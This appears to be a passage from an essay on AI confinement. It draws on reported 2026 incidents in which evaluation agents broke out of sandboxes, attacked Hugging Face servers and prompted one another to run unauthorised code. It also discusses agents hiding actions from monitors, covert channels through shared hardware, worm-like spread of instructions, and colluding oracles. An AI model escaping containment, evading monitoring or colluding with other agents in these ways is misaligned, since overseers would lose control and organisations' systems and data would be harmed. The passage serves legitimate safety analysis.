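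### What the incidents can show about a superintelligence

Tests on current AI systems can show that a box is inadequate, but they cannot establish that it would hold a much more capable AI. A barrier that fails against the agents of 2026 would presumably also fail against a superintelligence that wanted to get past it. But a sandbox that withstands a million attempts by present systems may still have a flaw that only a better attacker would find.

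The July agents also had modest aims. They were trying to pass an evaluation, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers. Most of them already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring system required more, so the attack did not improve their scores. An AI without long-term ambitions can still leave a box if something outside would help it do its task better and the box lets it reach that thing. This is why the design for BoMAI, the agent that cares only about its current session, includes a sealed room.

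The incidents provide less evidence about the claim that confinement barely limits what a superintelligence can achieve. Gaining access to a company's servers is far less than a free AI could achieve. The agents lost that access once people understood what was happening, and developers closed many of the routes the agents had used. An AI that planned further ahead might have avoided the heavy activity that crashed a server and drew attention, but nobody can tell from these agents how often a more careful system would succeed.

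They are also weak evidence about persuasion, because the July agents got out mainly through software. But they did show how easily agents influence one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Others saw the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents trained in similar ways evidently do not always act alike, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one AI to check another.

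The July agents' cooperation also casts doubt on one of Turchin's estimates. He argued that an oracle with an IQ of 100 would be globally safe even if people ran it a billion times, because no single run could take over the world. That is plausible if the runs stay separate, but these agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so together they could do things a single agent probably could not. Keepers need to limit what a whole population of agents can do, as well as how capable each one is.

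### Current proposals

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out a different mix of defences for each stage of a model's life. The company contains its models in sandboxes during research. It relies more on behavioural tests and close monitoring once its own staff begin to use a model, and adds protection against misuse after release. These layers resemble Turchin's levels, and their value also depends on whether they fail independently.

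METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times article, OpenAI has since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. An agent that can disable its monitor weakens every other barrier, because it can then attack each one as often as it likes. In the earlier example, this would be like going from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

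OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. A safety case is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, as in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI treats the standard of aviation or nuclear power as a goal, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. Its evidence also includes large-scale attacks by its own agents. This could catch many ordinary flaws, but the company would still be judging its own confinement measures unless outsiders had the power to reject the case.

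OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in training may not have completed their safety training, so research environments differ from the ones customers use. Containment is therefore more important during research than after release, and a good record among customers is little evidence of how an unfinished model will behave.

Green worries that isolating each agent separately isn't enough. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another that changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants read each other's messages through email or shared documents, a harmful instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm. This could happen without any assistant leaving its sandbox, because the messages would travel through channels that the assistants' owners had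 deliberately opened.

The same problem affects the Oxford paper's plan to have several oracles check one another. The keepers would ask the same question of several oracles that cannot communicate, then compare the answers. A lie would succeed only if all the oracles told the same one. If there are ten equally attractive lies and three dishonest oracles each pick one at random, they all agree only one time in a hundred. The paper recommends using oracles that have different motives and don't know one another's, which makes them less likely to choose the same lie.

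But three copies of one model would not choose their lies at random. They might all choose the same obvious lie, and comparing their answers would then provide no protection. Keepers would do better with systems from different developers, trained on different data, though most large language models learn from much the same human writing. Keepers would also have to prevent the oracles from communicating. In OpenAI's tests during the September pause, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged information through the hardware they shared, much as Lampson warned in 1973 that programs could. Running each oracle on its own computer in a separate building would remove that channel, but the person who carries the question between buildings could still carry a message hidden in an earlier answer.
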